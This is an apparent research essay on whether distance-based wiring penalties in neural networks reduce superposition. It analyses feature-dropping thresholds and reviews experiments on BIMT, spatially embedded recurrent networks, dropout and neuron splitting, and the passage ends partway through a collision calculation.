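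Features may be more crowded in Wołczyk and colleagues' networks, because the penalty on placing neurons close together applies to every neuron in a layer, whether or not the network uses it. A group of features that need to be near one another would then have fewer neurons nearby.

### Separation between and within modules

Locality also discourages one neuron from serving features in different parts of the network. Suppose that two features each have an input and an output directly above and below each other, with connections of length 1, and that a sideways distance D separates the two features. With one dedicated neuron each, they cost 4. If they share a neuron somewhere between them, its connections to the two inputs have a total length of 2 + D, and so do its connections to the two outputs. The minimum cost is then

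2(2 + D) = 4 + 2D

wherever between them the neuron lies. At D = 10, sharing costs 24, six times as much as separate neurons. At D = 0, the distance penalty disappears, and locality gives the network no reason to keep the features apart.

A network could therefore form modules, separate groups of neurons that serve different tasks, while the neurons within each module remain polysemantic. If a module also concentrates its features in the same few positions, the crowding could even increase superposition.

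Wołczyk and colleagues' main experiment supports the first half of this prediction. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, assigned each neuron in the later layers to the task it was most strongly connected to, and tested each task with the other task's neurons disabled. When each input combined a digit and a clothing picture in one image, disabling those neurons reduced the average accuracy of ordinary networks from 88% to 70%, while networks with the spatial penalties stayed at 89%. The ordinary networks had no sparsity penalty, so the comparison can't separate the effect of locality from that of a plain L1 penalty.

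The results were weaker when each input contained only one picture. The spatial networks' accuracy then fell from 92% to 84%, and the ordinary networks' accuracy fell from 92% to 33%. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that networks are more likely to use the same neurons for both tasks if they never perform them at the same time. Research on superposition gives reason to expect this, because features that never occur together can share neurons with little interference.

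This test can't detect sharing within a task. A neuron in the digit module might respond to both loops and slanted strokes, and disabling the clothing neurons wouldn't reveal that.

Liu and colleagues' formula-fitting experiments provide weak evidence that wiring costs reduce superposition within a module. When two outputs depended on different pairs of inputs, the network split into two parallel modules. In another task, the three outputs had terms in common: x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One layer of that network had exactly three active neurons, one for each square, and the outputs shared them. This is the one-feature-per-neuron arrangement that the wiring argument predicts. The evidence is weak because the inputs were almost never zero, and toy models rarely put such dense features in superposition even without a wiring cost.

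### If neurons are scarce

One objection is that neurons may themselves be scarce or penalized. If each active neuron in the three-feature example added a fixed amount to the wiring cost, superposition would avoid that amount once by using one fewer neuron. Its total cost would be lower if the amount were more than 3.8, nearly twice the wiring cost of a dedicated neuron. Liu and colleagues' penalty has no such term. The closest is its term for biases, which counts against superposition in this example because only the superposed network needs a bias.

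Theoretical limits also suggest that superposition reduces the number of neurons a network needs, but not much else. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute many logical functions at once, such as whether two particular features are both present. They prove that, ignoring constant factors, computing m functions requires at least √(m log m) neurons and at least m log m bits to describe the network's parameters. For a million functions, that is about 4,500 neurons and 20 million bits.

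The same task would take a million dedicated neurons, each with two incoming connections and one outgoing one. Recording which two of a million possible inputs each neuron reads would take about 40 million bits, which is not much more than the minimum for any network. Superposition could therefore reduce the number of neurons more than two hundredfold, but it couldn't shorten the network's description nearly as much. Adler and Shavit's construction for computing in superposition uses on the order of m log² m parameters, compared with three million connections for the dedicated neurons. Bits and parameter counts are not the same as total absolute weight, so these limits don't prove anything about a wiring cost, but they suggest the same conclusion as the three-feature example.

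Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to help a great deal when the number of neurons is fixed. But they argue that the number of arithmetic operations is a more fundamental limit, and that superposition may not be the best choice under that limit. A wiring cost limits connection weight, and Kong and colleagues' experiments also suggest that, when the number of weights is fixed, more neurons mean less interference.

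The reply is strongest when a layer has fewer neurons than features. If the example network has only two neurons, it can't give each of its three features its own. Representing only two features would have a wiring cost of 4, so adding the third in superposition raises the wiring cost by 5.8, almost three times as much as a feature with its own neuron would. The larger this increase, the more likely the network is to leave the third feature out.

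## The case that networks drop features instead

Both arguments so far compare ways of representing a fixed set of features, but a network can also reduce its wiring cost by dropping some of them. If representing a feature reduces the error by less than its connections add to the penalty, training shrinks those connections to zero and the network makes slightly larger errors.

If a wiring-cost penalty makes a network drop features along with neurons, the number of features per active neuron may stay the same. An experimenter who assumed that all the features had survived would calculate a higher ratio and wrongly report an increase in superposition.

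### The dropping threshold

No published work appears to have calculated when a wiring cost makes a feature not worth keeping, but the simplest case needs only a little algebra. Take a feature with its own neuron and two connections of length 1. Let v be the feature's mean squared value times its importance, which is also the prediction loss from leaving it out. If the path has gain c, the output reproduces a fraction c of the feature, and the minimum wiring cost is 2√c. The feature's contribution to the total loss is therefore

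v(1 − c)² + 2λ√c

Dropping the feature (c = 0) gives a loss of v. The best nonzero gain satisfies 2v(1 − c)√c = λ, where the slope of the expression is zero. At the threshold, keeping the feature gives exactly the same loss as dropping it, which simplifies to v(2 − c)√c = 2λ. Both equations hold only if 2 − c = 4(1 − c), so c = 2/3, and substituting this back gives

v = (3/2)^(3/2) λ ≈ 1.84λ

Below this threshold, dropping the feature gives the lower loss. Just above it, the loss is lowest when the feature is kept at two thirds of its full strength, so the optimal gain jumps from 2/3 to zero instead of fading out. *L1/2 Regularization* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2013) gives a general formula for penalties that grow with a square root, which yields the same threshold and gain. Weight decay has a minimum penalty proportional to c, so it shrinks a feature smoothly, reaching zero at v = λ.

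The table applies the threshold to five features at the weakest and strongest penalties that Liu, Gan and Tegmark used in their formula-fitting experiments. If each feature has an importance of 1 and, when present, takes values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the five values of v correspond to features present 90%, 30%, 9%, 3% and 0.9% of the time.

| Feature | v | Gain at λ = 0.001 | Gain at λ = 0.01 |
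|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.82 | 0 |

The stronger penalty reduces five features on five neurons to three features on three neurons. The two missing features account for only 3% of the total v, so losing them would barely change the network's overall error.

Longer connections raise the threshold to 1.84λ√(d₁d₂). If both connections have length 3, the threshold triples, and at λ = 0.01 the network would drop feature 3 as well. In Liu, Gan and Tegmark's formula-fitting networks, the threshold ranges from about 0.18λ for a path straight through the network to 3.9λ for one that crosses its full width twice. Locality can therefore make a network drop a useful feature with a long path before a less useful one with a short path. Under a plain L1 penalty, v alone would determine the order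 in which the network drops these features.

Training may not find the best choice, however. With both weights equal to w, they grow only while w(1 − w²) is greater than λ/(2v). For feature 3 at λ = 0.01, both weights have to start above about 0.17, or the penalty shrinks them to zero even though keeping the feature would give a lower loss. If the experimenter instead trains the network without a penalty and then raises λ slowly, the network can keep a feature even when dropping it would give a lower loss. The feature can survive until λ is so large that v is only about 1.30λ, well below the threshold. Two networks with the same final λ could therefore represent different numbers of features.

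### Features without a free neuron

A network drops features more readily when they have to share neurons. In the earlier example with three binary features and two neurons, representing the third feature in superposition added 5.8 to the wiring cost. If each feature is present with probability p and has an importance of 1, leaving out the third adds p to the prediction loss, while including it adds 5p² + p³ from interference and 5.8λ from wiring.

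For p = 0.1, the third feature is worth including only if λ is below about 0.008. If it had its own neuron, it would be worth including up to a λ of about 0.054, more than six times as high.

As a feature becomes rarer (p falls), the interference it causes shrinks with p², while the benefit of representing it shrinks with p. The wiring penalty stays fixed, so it eventually outweighs the benefit. At p = 0.01, λ would have to be below about 0.0016 for the feature to be worth representing. These limits keep the weights at the values used earlier, and adjusting them would change the numbers somewhat. The rare features that are easiest to put in superposition are therefore also among the first that a wiring penalty removes, unless errors on them have a high importance.

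### When toy models drop features and when they pack them

The closest published test of this idea used weight decay. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with 1,000 features, some much more frequent than others, and 10 to 100 hidden dimensions. They varied the strength of weight decay, including negative values that pushed each feature's weight vector towards length 1.

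With negative weight decay, the network represented nearly all the features. With strong weight decay, it kept mainly the most frequent ones, and the number it represented fell to roughly the number of dimensions. In a network with 50 dimensions, that would mean going from about 20 features per dimension to about one. The loss closely matched the total contribution of the missing features, as expected if the network represents the others almost perfectly.

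The layer could have fit the missing features, since networks of the same width with more superposition had lower loss. The weight penalty caused the network to drop them. But the number of dimensions was fixed, so dropping features had to lower the ratio of features to dimensions. A wiring cost could remove neurons along with features and leave that ratio unchanged.

Networks can also drop features without any weight penalty. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average, and varied the width of the hidden layer. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one well represented and the other with weights close to zero, though all were statistically identical. As the layer got wider, the well-represented group grew until it included every feature.

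The change happens because the error from dropping a feature doesn't depend on the layer's width, while interference gets worse as the layer narrows. Guo and colleagues estimate that the width needed to represent everything grows roughly as

E log(n/E)

where n is the number of features, E is the average number present at once and log is the natural logarithm. For their example, this gives a width of about 265. Their trained networks represented all 10,000 features at widths of 350 and above, so the estimate is approximate but of the right size.

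This result suggests that the first and third arguments could both be right, at different widths. Suppose a wiring cost gradually narrows such a layer from 3,000 dimensions to 350. If the network keeps all 10,000 features, the number of features per dimension rises from about 3 to 29, as the first argument predicts. If the layer keeps narrowing, the network starts to drop features and the ratio stops rising. In Guo and colleagues' networks, the ratio peaked around this transition. Their theory predicts that for extremely sparse features, the ratio would stay constant at widths below the transition. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features.

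Even the narrowest layers Guo and colleagues trained always represented more features than they had dimensions. For rare, independent features, they show that adding one more feature as the opposite of an existing one always causes less error than leaving it out, so interference alone never makes it best to remove all superposition. A wiring cost could make that best, because the extra feature also needs connections. If the feature's v is below the dropping threshold, those connections add more to the total loss than the feature saves. The penalty would probably also make networks start dropping features at larger widths than in Guo and colleagues' experiments, which didn't include one.

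When features differed in frequency, Guo and colleagues' networks represented the rarest ones last. A wiring cost should strengthen this tendency, because rarer features have a lower v at equal importance.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied when a single ReLU readout can identify exactly which binary features are present in a packed representation. For suitable arrangements of feature directions in d dimensions, they prove that this works with high probability when up to about d/log n random features are present on average, ignoring constant factors. To guarantee it for every possible combination, the number present has to be much smaller, on the order of √d. These limits don't include any penalty for the connections that packing needs.

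### Evidence from dropout and compression

Experiments with dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, also show that a constraint can reduce the number of features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three tasks. Each input contained four bits for each task and a signal that selected one task. The network had to determine whether the number of ones among that task's bits was odd or even. The hidden layer had 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from zero to 90%.

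To count features, Bereska and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the hidden layer's activity down into a larger set of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They calculated each candidate's share pᵢ of the total activity and defined the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

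As the dropout rate increased, the number of effective features fell by up to 50%, and so did accuracy, though not necessarily by the same amount. The decline was sharp in narrow networks and smaller in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, because earlier work had shown that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. They propose that each feature spreads over several neurons so that it remains available when some are switched off, which leaves less room for other features. If so, neurons can become more polysemantic while superposition falls, because several neurons encode the same few features.

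Dropout is only an analogy for wiring costs, and the mechanism may even be the reverse, since dropout favors redundant copies of a feature while a wiring cost penalizes them. Dropout also leaves every neuron in the trained network, so the ratio falls when features disappear, whereas a wiring cost can remove neurons as well. F can also fall when activity becomes less evenly distributed, even if every feature survives. The drop in accuracy suggests the networks lost something useful, but Bereska and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and recommend using F for comparisons rather than as a literal count.

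In another experiment, they narrowed the layers directly, compressing the internal activity of small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences into progressively fewer dimensions. The reversal network began with 45 dimensions but needed only about 12 effective features, so compression at first removed unused space, and the ratio of features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 towards 1. Below that point, the number of features fell along with the number of dimensions, and then performance collapsed. The sorting network behaved the same way, with about ten features.

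Bereska and colleagues attribute the lack of superposition to the tasks, which use most features on most inputs. Their result is the clearest published example of the number of features falling along with the number of dimensions, although the compression was unrelated to connection lengths or weights.

### Features too valuable to drop

The argument that networks drop features fails if every feature is worth much more than its wiring. An input with an importance of 1, spread evenly between −1 and 1, has a v of about 0.33. At λ = 0.01, the highest dropping threshold in Liu, Gan and Tegmark's formula-fitting networks is about 0.039, so even the longest connections would be worth keeping. Simple formulas in which every input matters are therefore a poor test of whether wiring costs remove features.

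Some features are valuable only in combination, so v can't describe them individually. In the odd-or-even task, ignoring one of the four bits makes the other three useless if the bits are random, because the missing bit is equally likely to change the answer or leave it unchanged. To save wiring by dropping features, the penalty therefore has to eliminate the whole task. If the three tasks are equally common, eliminating one reduces the best possible accuracy from 100% to about 83%.

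If dropping features would add too much error and too few neurons are available nearby, the features have to share neurons. The best candidates for sharing are rare features with high importance. For example, a binary feature with an importance of 1,000 that is present in one of every 1,000 inputs has a v of 1, far above the threshold at any λ in the table. Putting two such features in opposition on one linear neuron gives an expected error of only 0.002, while dropping one of them gives an error of 1.

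## What spatially trained networks show

Researchers have trained networks with wiring costs on formulas, group theory, handwritten digits and simulated psychology experiments. None of these experiments measured superposition, but they do test two assumptions behind the arguments above: that penalizing distance leaves fewer active neurons than a plain L1 penalty does, and that it keeps different functions apart.

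Much of the evidence comes from Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), a method by Liu, Gan and Tegmark. Every 200 training steps, BIMT ranks the neurons in each layer by the total absolute weight of their connections. It then swaps each of the highest-ranked neurons (six per layer for formula tasks, 30 for most other tasks) with whichever neuron in the same layer would shorten the wiring most, if any would. Gradient descent alone can get stuck with long connections, presumably because gradually moving a function from one neuron to another would raise the loss.

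### Neuron counts under BIMT and plain L1

Liu, Gan and Tegmark compared the penalties on one small problem, training a network with two hidden layers to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. They trained it with no penalty, with L1 alone, with L1 plus either distance or swapping, and with all three. The network trained with all three formed two parallel modules. Its test loss was slightly higher than with no penalty but lower than with L1 alone.

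They then set the smallest weights and biases to zero, raising the threshold step by step. The networks trained with a distance penalty gave the best trade-off between test loss and the number of remaining parameters, with or without swapping, so the advantage over plain L1 seems to come from the distance penalty.

That experiment counted parameters, though, and a network can lose many parameters without losing a neuron. It also varied the pruning threshold but not λ. Distance raises the average penalty at a given λ, so part of the advantage could come from a stronger penalty.

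In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) counted neurons and made a fairer comparison. They trained a recurrent network on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. Its 400 hidden neurons, which feed their activity back to one another at each time step, sat on a 20 × 20 grid. The penalty combined plain L1 on all weights and biases with a distance-weighted term for connections between hidden neurons.

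Liu, Khona and colleagues found only about 100 active neurons after training. They counted a neuron as active if its task variances, which measure how much its activity varies within each task, added up to more than 0.001. A neuron's activity can vary without affecting the output, so a pruning check is still needed to determine how many of these neurons are active by the definition used here.

The neurons that remained were in the middle of the grid, probably because central neurons are closer to the others. On a square with sides of length 1, the average distance to the other neurons, measured along the grid lines, is 0.5 from the centre and 1 from a corner. This experiment weighted the two parts of the penalty equally, so a corner neuron connected to the whole grid incurs a penalty about a third higher per unit of connection weight than a central one.

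Liu, Khona and colleagues compared BIMT with plain L1 by plotting error against the number of active neurons. This is a better test than comparing two networks at the same λ because it shows which penalty leaves fewer active neurons for a given error. With the neurons on a grid, BIMT had the better trade-off, both for active neurons and for total wiring length. With the neurons in a line, the two methods had similar trade-offs. They were also similar in a harder experiment with 84 tasks, but that network was one-dimensional too, so the layout alone might explain both results.

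Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, controlled for penalty strength differently. They trained recurrent networks of 128 spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, to recognize spoken digits. When they penalized connections by distance, they divided each distance by the network's average, which kept the penalty's overall strength close to that of plain L1.

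At the strongest setting, Mészáros and colleagues could remove all the recurrent connections from the networks that had no distance penalty without losing accuracy. They report this only for those networks, which suggests that the distance-penalized networks still used some of their recurrent connections. A distance penalty barely penalizes very short connections, so it can preserve connections that plain L1 would eliminate. Neurons could remain active even without recurrent connections, because they still received input and contributed to the output.

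A wiring cost can shrink the active set more than plain L1 does, but the only clear case is the two-dimensional grid in *Growing Brains*. Most of the shrinkage probably comes from the L1 part of the penalty.

### How much accuracy the networks lost

If the small networks had dropped useful features, their errors should have increased. Liu, Gan and Tegmark report the following results.

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
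|---|---|---|---|
| Two outputs with separate inputs | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three outputs with shared squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance between two points | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| In-context regression | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Two crescents ("two moons") | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Rearrangements of four objects | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
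| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The loss increases most, in relative terms, for the distance formula, where it is almost 11 times higher with BIMT. That higher loss is still only about 0.5% of the variance of the correct answers. The network can't have lost anything that matters much to the output, so most of the neurons it lost were probably unnecessary.

The digit results are less clear. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, which means a third more errors. Some of the extra errors could come from dropping features that matter for only a few unusual digits. But Liu, Gan and Tegmark didn't examine which images the network got wrong, and any penalty that limits weights could also have reduced accuracy without removing a feature.

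### What the remaining neurons represent

On the two-moons task, the network first learned to fit the data and then lost connections to both outputs. From about step 3,000, the useful neurons kept connections to only one output. Distance may explain this last change. Only the difference between the outputs affects the classification, so a weight of 1 to one output has the same effect as weights of 0.5 to that output and −0.5 to the other. Plain L1 penalizes both arrangements equally, whereas a distance-based penalty is lower when the whole weight goes to the nearer output.

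Liu, Gan and Tegmark wrote out the finished network as a formula. Four of its six hidden neurons receive the inputs directly, and each receives only one coordinate. One receives x₂, and the other three receive x₁ and together give the boundary its curved shape. If the coordinates are the features, the first layer has half a feature per active neuron. Fitting the function's shape takes several neurons for x₁, and the network has enough neurons that the coordinates don't have to share any.

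The algebraic tasks show how much the ratio depends on what counts as a feature. In one, the network had to add two whole numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. It represented each number by an embedding, a list of 32 trainable values. BIMT reduced the embeddings to seven active neurons, in three groups that fed three modules. In two of the groups, the 59 numbers lay on a circle in two dimensions, and in the third they formed a bow tie in three dimensions.

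If each number is a feature, the seven neurons represent 59 features, or 8.4 per neuron. But if the features are the coordinates of the circles and the bow tie, there is exactly one per neuron. Earlier researchers had found similar circles in networks trained without BIMT, but they had to rotate the embeddings to see them. Here the circles lined up with individual neurons, probably because the L1 penalty also applied to the embeddings, as Liu, Gan and Tegmark suggest. The penalty seems to have reduced polysemanticity, as we would expect from the earlier rotation example, but we can't infer from this whether superposition changed.

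The network needed all three modules to answer accurately. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on which module Liu, Gan and Tegmark removed. Guessing would give 1.7%. It seems more likely that each module narrows down the possible answers than that the modules work by majority vote, the comparison Liu, Gan and Tegmark make. If each module were reliable on its own, the remaining two could still agree on the right answer. Neighbouring points on a circle of 59 are only 6.1° apart, which makes nearby answers hard to distinguish, but another circle that arranges the numbers in a different order could separate them.

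Changing the initial weights by random amounts of around one millionth noticeably changed the network's arrangement, although its branching structure remained similar. Counts of features or neurons should therefore be averaged over several training runs.

The other algebraic task used S₄, the group of all 24 ways to rearrange four objects. The network had to predict the result of performing one rearrangement after another. Only nine of its embedding neurons stayed active. One was positive for even rearrangements and negative for odd ones. The others had values close to 1, −1 or 0 and responded to sets of rearrangements that belong together in group theory. Each neuron therefore responds to many rearrangements but can still have a single meaning.

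Mathematicians can represent S₄ with 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark present the nine active neurons as exact agreement with that theory. But when they tried to convert the matrices into the learned embeddings with a linear transformation, the best fit still had a squared error equal to 56% of the embeddings' total squared size. The neurons evidently don't just hold a linear transformation of the nine matrix entries, so having the expected number of active neurons doesn't establish that they represent the expected features.

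### A variable that no single neuron encodes

The in-context regression experiment gives the clearest reason not to assign one meaning to each surviving neuron. Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on sequences that contained one solved example, x₁ and y₁ = wx₁, and a new input x. The network had to predict wx. Because w changed from one sequence to the next, the network had to infer it from the example.

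After training with BIMT, the network used few neurons and still predicted well. Several of the active neurons correlated with w, but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons, such as 8 and 9 or 11 and 19, encoded it jointly and nonlinearly. In a second version of the task, where x₁ could be close to zero, three neurons correlated with w, and again none could predict it alone.

An experimenter who studied the neurons one at a time would find only weak evidence of w, the variable that relates the example to the answer. But joint encoding doesn't show that the network used superposition. Each sequence contains only three independent numbers (x₁, w and x), and the two pairs alone include four neurons, so each number could have had its own neuron. These neurons are probably mixed, because a neuron that correlates with w without determining it must also vary with something else. But two neurons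 can each carry a mixture of two variables and still allow a decoder to recover both.

The result also conflicts with the prediction that wiring costs move each feature onto a single neuron. This may be because the network only has to output y₁x/x₁, not w itself, and it may compute that output from intermediate quantities that don't separate w from the inputs. The earlier square-root argument also assumed a path through one ReLU neuron, whereas a transformer multiplies internal signals in its attention layers.

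The capacity formula wouldn't be enough to measure superposition here, because when two neurons encode a variable nonlinearly, that variable may not have a single direction. An experimenter could train nonlinear decoders for w, x₁ and x and test whether they can still recover all three as the penalty removes neurons.

Handwritten digits might have been a better test, because images contain many more possible features. Liu, Gan and Tegmark found 38 strongly connected neurons in the first layer of one network and plotted their incoming weights. The patterns extended across much of the image and were more complex than those of edge detectors. We can't tell from the plots alone whether such a neuron detects one complicated shape or several simpler ones.

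### Spatial grouping

There is stronger evidence that penalising distance groups similar neurons together. Liu, Khona and colleagues clustered the important neurons in their recurrent network by how their activity varied across the tasks. They then measured the area each cluster covered and counted the isolated neurons, which had no neuron from the same cluster in any of the eight neighbouring positions. They compared these results with 10,000 random shuffles of the important neurons. Networks trained with BIMT were far more tightly grouped than the shuffled versions, but those trained with plain L1 or no penalty were not. The one-dimensional and 84-task networks gave similar results.

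Most strong connections were short, but their lengths had a second peak at about 0.6. Liu, Khona and colleagues think these longer connections probably join different modules. The modules are therefore unlikely to be fully separate, and a neuron at either end of a long connection could still serve more than one module.

The comparison with plain L1 is also less informative than it looks. Position has no effect on training under plain L1, so there is no reason for similar neurons to end up side by side. BIMT can bring them together just by swapping neurons' positions, which leaves each neuron's responses unchanged. A stricter baseline would be a network trained with plain L1 and then rearranged to shorten its wiring. If its neurons became just as tightly grouped, BIMT would have changed where the functions are but not how neurons divide them up.

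Mészáros and colleagues found spatial grouping even without a distance cost. In their networks, training moved the neurons, and the distance between two neurons set the delay of the signals between them. The researchers could accurately predict a hidden neuron's position from its 700 input weights, and inputs for similar sound frequencies tended to connect to the same area. Timing alone can therefore lead a network to organize its functions in space. Adding a distance cost strengthened the relationship between input weights and position.

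Separate modules don't necessarily help with the task, either. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) tested networks in which each neuron received recurrent connections only from neurons with similar inputs, such as those in the same range of sound frequencies. Networks divided into disconnected modules this way performed the same as networks with random recurrent connections. The paper attributes this to the lack of a wiring cost, without which the networks gained nothing from a layout that saves wire.

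Measuring grouping early in training could overestimate how much of it the finished network retains. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes spatially embedded networks that learned a cognitive task and then predicted activity in human brain scans. Their spatial structure emerged first during training and partly faded as they learned the task.

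### Modularity, entropy and mixed selectivity

Related work uses spatially embedded recurrent networks (seRNNs), whose penalty multiplies each weight by the connection's length and by communicability, a measure of how easily signals can travel between two neurons along all routes through the network. The results therefore reflect both factors unless researchers test distance separately.

*Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham et al., 2024) compared seRNNs with plain L1 networks, using 100 hidden neurons in a three-dimensional box. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues trained 1,000 ordinary networks of each kind on a simple decision task and 100 spiking networks of each kind on spoken digits. On both tasks the seRNNs were more modular, with a larger share of their connection weight within groups of neurons rather than between them.

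The weights in the seRNNs also had lower entropy, a measure of how evenly a neuron's total connection weight is divided. A neuron with 100 equal connections has an entropy of 6.6 bits, and one with four has 2 bits. Networks penalized only for distance had the lowest entropy, which suggests that a distance penalty alone can concentrate the weights on fewer connections.

However, low entropy doesn't show whether features share neurons. If two features each have a single connection into a layer, the entropy of each feature's connections is zero whether the two connections lead to the same neuron or to different ones. Modularity has a similar limitation, because the neurons within a module can each serve one feature or several.

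Entropy and modularity don't always change together, either. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) trained 11 kinds of recurrent network, several of which used the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. The most accurate kind had low entropy but only weak modularity. Another, which used a different version of the communicability term, was both accurate and strongly modular. Concentrated wiring alone therefore doesn't show that a network has separated its functions.

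Mészáros and colleagues found a similar discrepancy between two measures of grouping. Modularity kept rising as they strengthened the distance cost, whereas under plain L1 it peaked before the strongest setting. But plain L1 increased clustering more, which is the tendency of a neuron's neighbours in the network to be connected to each other. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (2025) reports that a limited range of wiring costs improved both performance and these measures of structure. A comparison at a single penalty strength could therefore miss the effect or exaggerate it.

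None of these measurements count the features that each neuron represents. The closest result comes from *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, 2023), which introduced seRNNs and found that they use a mixed-selective code. A mixed-selective neuron responds to more than one task variable, such as the location of a goal and the options for reaching it. Sheeran and colleagues ask when neurons become mixed or respond to a single variable, but they measure weights and network dynamics rather than selectivity.

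Mixed selectivity counts against the idea that a wiring cost always leaves one feature per neuron, but it is not evidence of superposition. In the decision task that Sheeran and colleagues took from this earlier work, the network sees one of four goals, remembers it, and then chooses between two options. A network with 100 neurons has far more than it needs to represent these variables separately. Because the correct choice depends on both the goal and the options, a neuron that combines them may just be computing the answer.

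The larger set of tasks in *Growing Brains* doesn't clearly require superposition either. The network had 53 inputs and 17 outputs, so even if each one were a separate feature, the roughly 100 important neurons would be enough. The network might have needed more features for its intermediate steps, but Liu, Khona and colleagues didn't count them.

The spoken-digit networks come closer to being short of neurons. The version that Mészáros and colleagues trained has 700 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. But inputs for neighbouring frequencies carry similar information, so the number of independent features could be much smaller than 700. The features also all come from the same set of recordings, which makes it hard to vary how many the network needs or how often they occur together.

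## Whether fewer neurons or fewer connections cause sharing

A wiring-cost penalty removes neurons and connections together, so we can't tell from spatially trained networks which removal makes features share neurons. Removing neurons could increase sharing because fewer are left to represent the features, but removing connections could reduce it because a neuron with fewer inputs responds to fewer features. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the number of neurons or connections while holding the other roughly constant, though none of them used a distance penalty.

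### Splitting neurons without adding connections

Kong and colleagues start with a network that has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and train it until it has almost stopped improving. They then replace each hidden neuron with several sub-neurons and divide its inputs among them, so that each incoming connection goes to exactly one sub-neuron. A neuron with 32 inputs might become two neurons with 16 inputs each. The number of incoming connections stays the same, but the split adds outgoing connections, so they delete the smallest weights until the total number of connections is back to its original value. They then train the split network and the original for equally long.

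The main example is a logic task with 32 true-or-false inputs in eight groups of four, called clauses. The answer is "true" if all four inputs in at least one clause are true. Each clause counts as a feature. The original network has eight hidden neurons, with 256 incoming weights and eight outgoing ones. Splitting each neuron in two gives 16 neurons with the same 256 incoming weights but 16 outgoing ones, so eight weights must be removed to keep the total the same.

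The original network was 78.7% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Dividing each neuron's inputs at random raised accuracy to 88.7%. Keeping the four inputs of each clause together raised it to 99.4%, but this requires knowing the features in advance.

Random splitting probably does worse because it breaks up clauses. A random two-way split keeps a clause's four inputs together only about 10% of the time. If eight neurons are split, there is about a 43% chance that all of them separate a given clause, so on average three or four of the eight clauses have no neuron that receives all their inputs. The network can still combine partial evidence from several neurons, which may be how it reaches 88.7%.

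Eight neurons are enough for this task, so the original network did not have too few. Kong and colleagues encode "true" as a number between 3 and 3.5 and "false" as one between 0 and 0.5. The inputs of a satisfied clause therefore add up to at least 12, and those of an unsatisfied clause to at most 11. A neuron that receives one clause's inputs with equal weights and has a suitable negative bias can distinguish the two cases. Eight such neurons would solve the task perfectly with 40 connections, compared with 264 in the original network.

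Training didn't find that solution, even after 1,000 or more passes through the data. The clauses shared neurons even though the network had enough to keep them apart, as in Lecomte and colleagues' work on incidental polysemanticity. Splitting by clause made a good arrangement easier to find.

### How much interference fell

Kong and colleagues measured feature capacity, which is 1 for a feature that overlaps with no other. With eight clauses and eight original neurons, the average capacity per clause was 0.49 before splitting, 0.87 after splitting by clause and 0.86 after splitting at random. The average cosine similarity between the neurons' weights, which is zero for weight vectors at right angles, fell from 0.29 to 0.15 after splitting by clause and to 0.17 after splitting at random.

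With 32 clauses, the original network was short of neurons. Its total capacity was 7.7, close to the maximum of 8 for eight neurons. Splitting by clause raised the total to 16.9, and splitting at random raised it to 13.8. Since total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, the network split by clause must have had more than 16 neurons, presumably because each original neuron was split four ways.

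Both measures improve partly by construction. Two sub-neurons made from the same neuron have no inputs in common, so their cosine similarity is zero. A random two-way split also halves the similarity, on average, between sub-neurons made from different neurons, before any further training. Capacity rises because inputs that shared a neuron no longer overlap there once they go to different sub-neurons. Overlap does fall, but this doesn't show that training reorganized the features. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the overlap had been harmful.

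In most of the logic experiments, splitting helped more when there were fewer neurons or more clauses, although the gains levelled off beyond about 16 clauses. Kong and colleagues also traced which connections help detect each clause, and found that splitting by clause generally reduced the share that served two or more clauses.

### Fewer inputs per neuron

Kong and colleagues also calculated how random splitting should affect collisions, meaning cases where one neuron receives all the inputs of two clauses. Suppose that each clause has k inputs and that each neuron becomes α sub-neurons, each with a random 1/α of the inputs. If there are many inputs, a sub-neuron receives all the inputs of two given clauses with a probability of about 1/α²ᵏ. Because there are α times as many neurons, the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of

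α × 1/α²ᵏ = 1/α²ᵏ⁻¹

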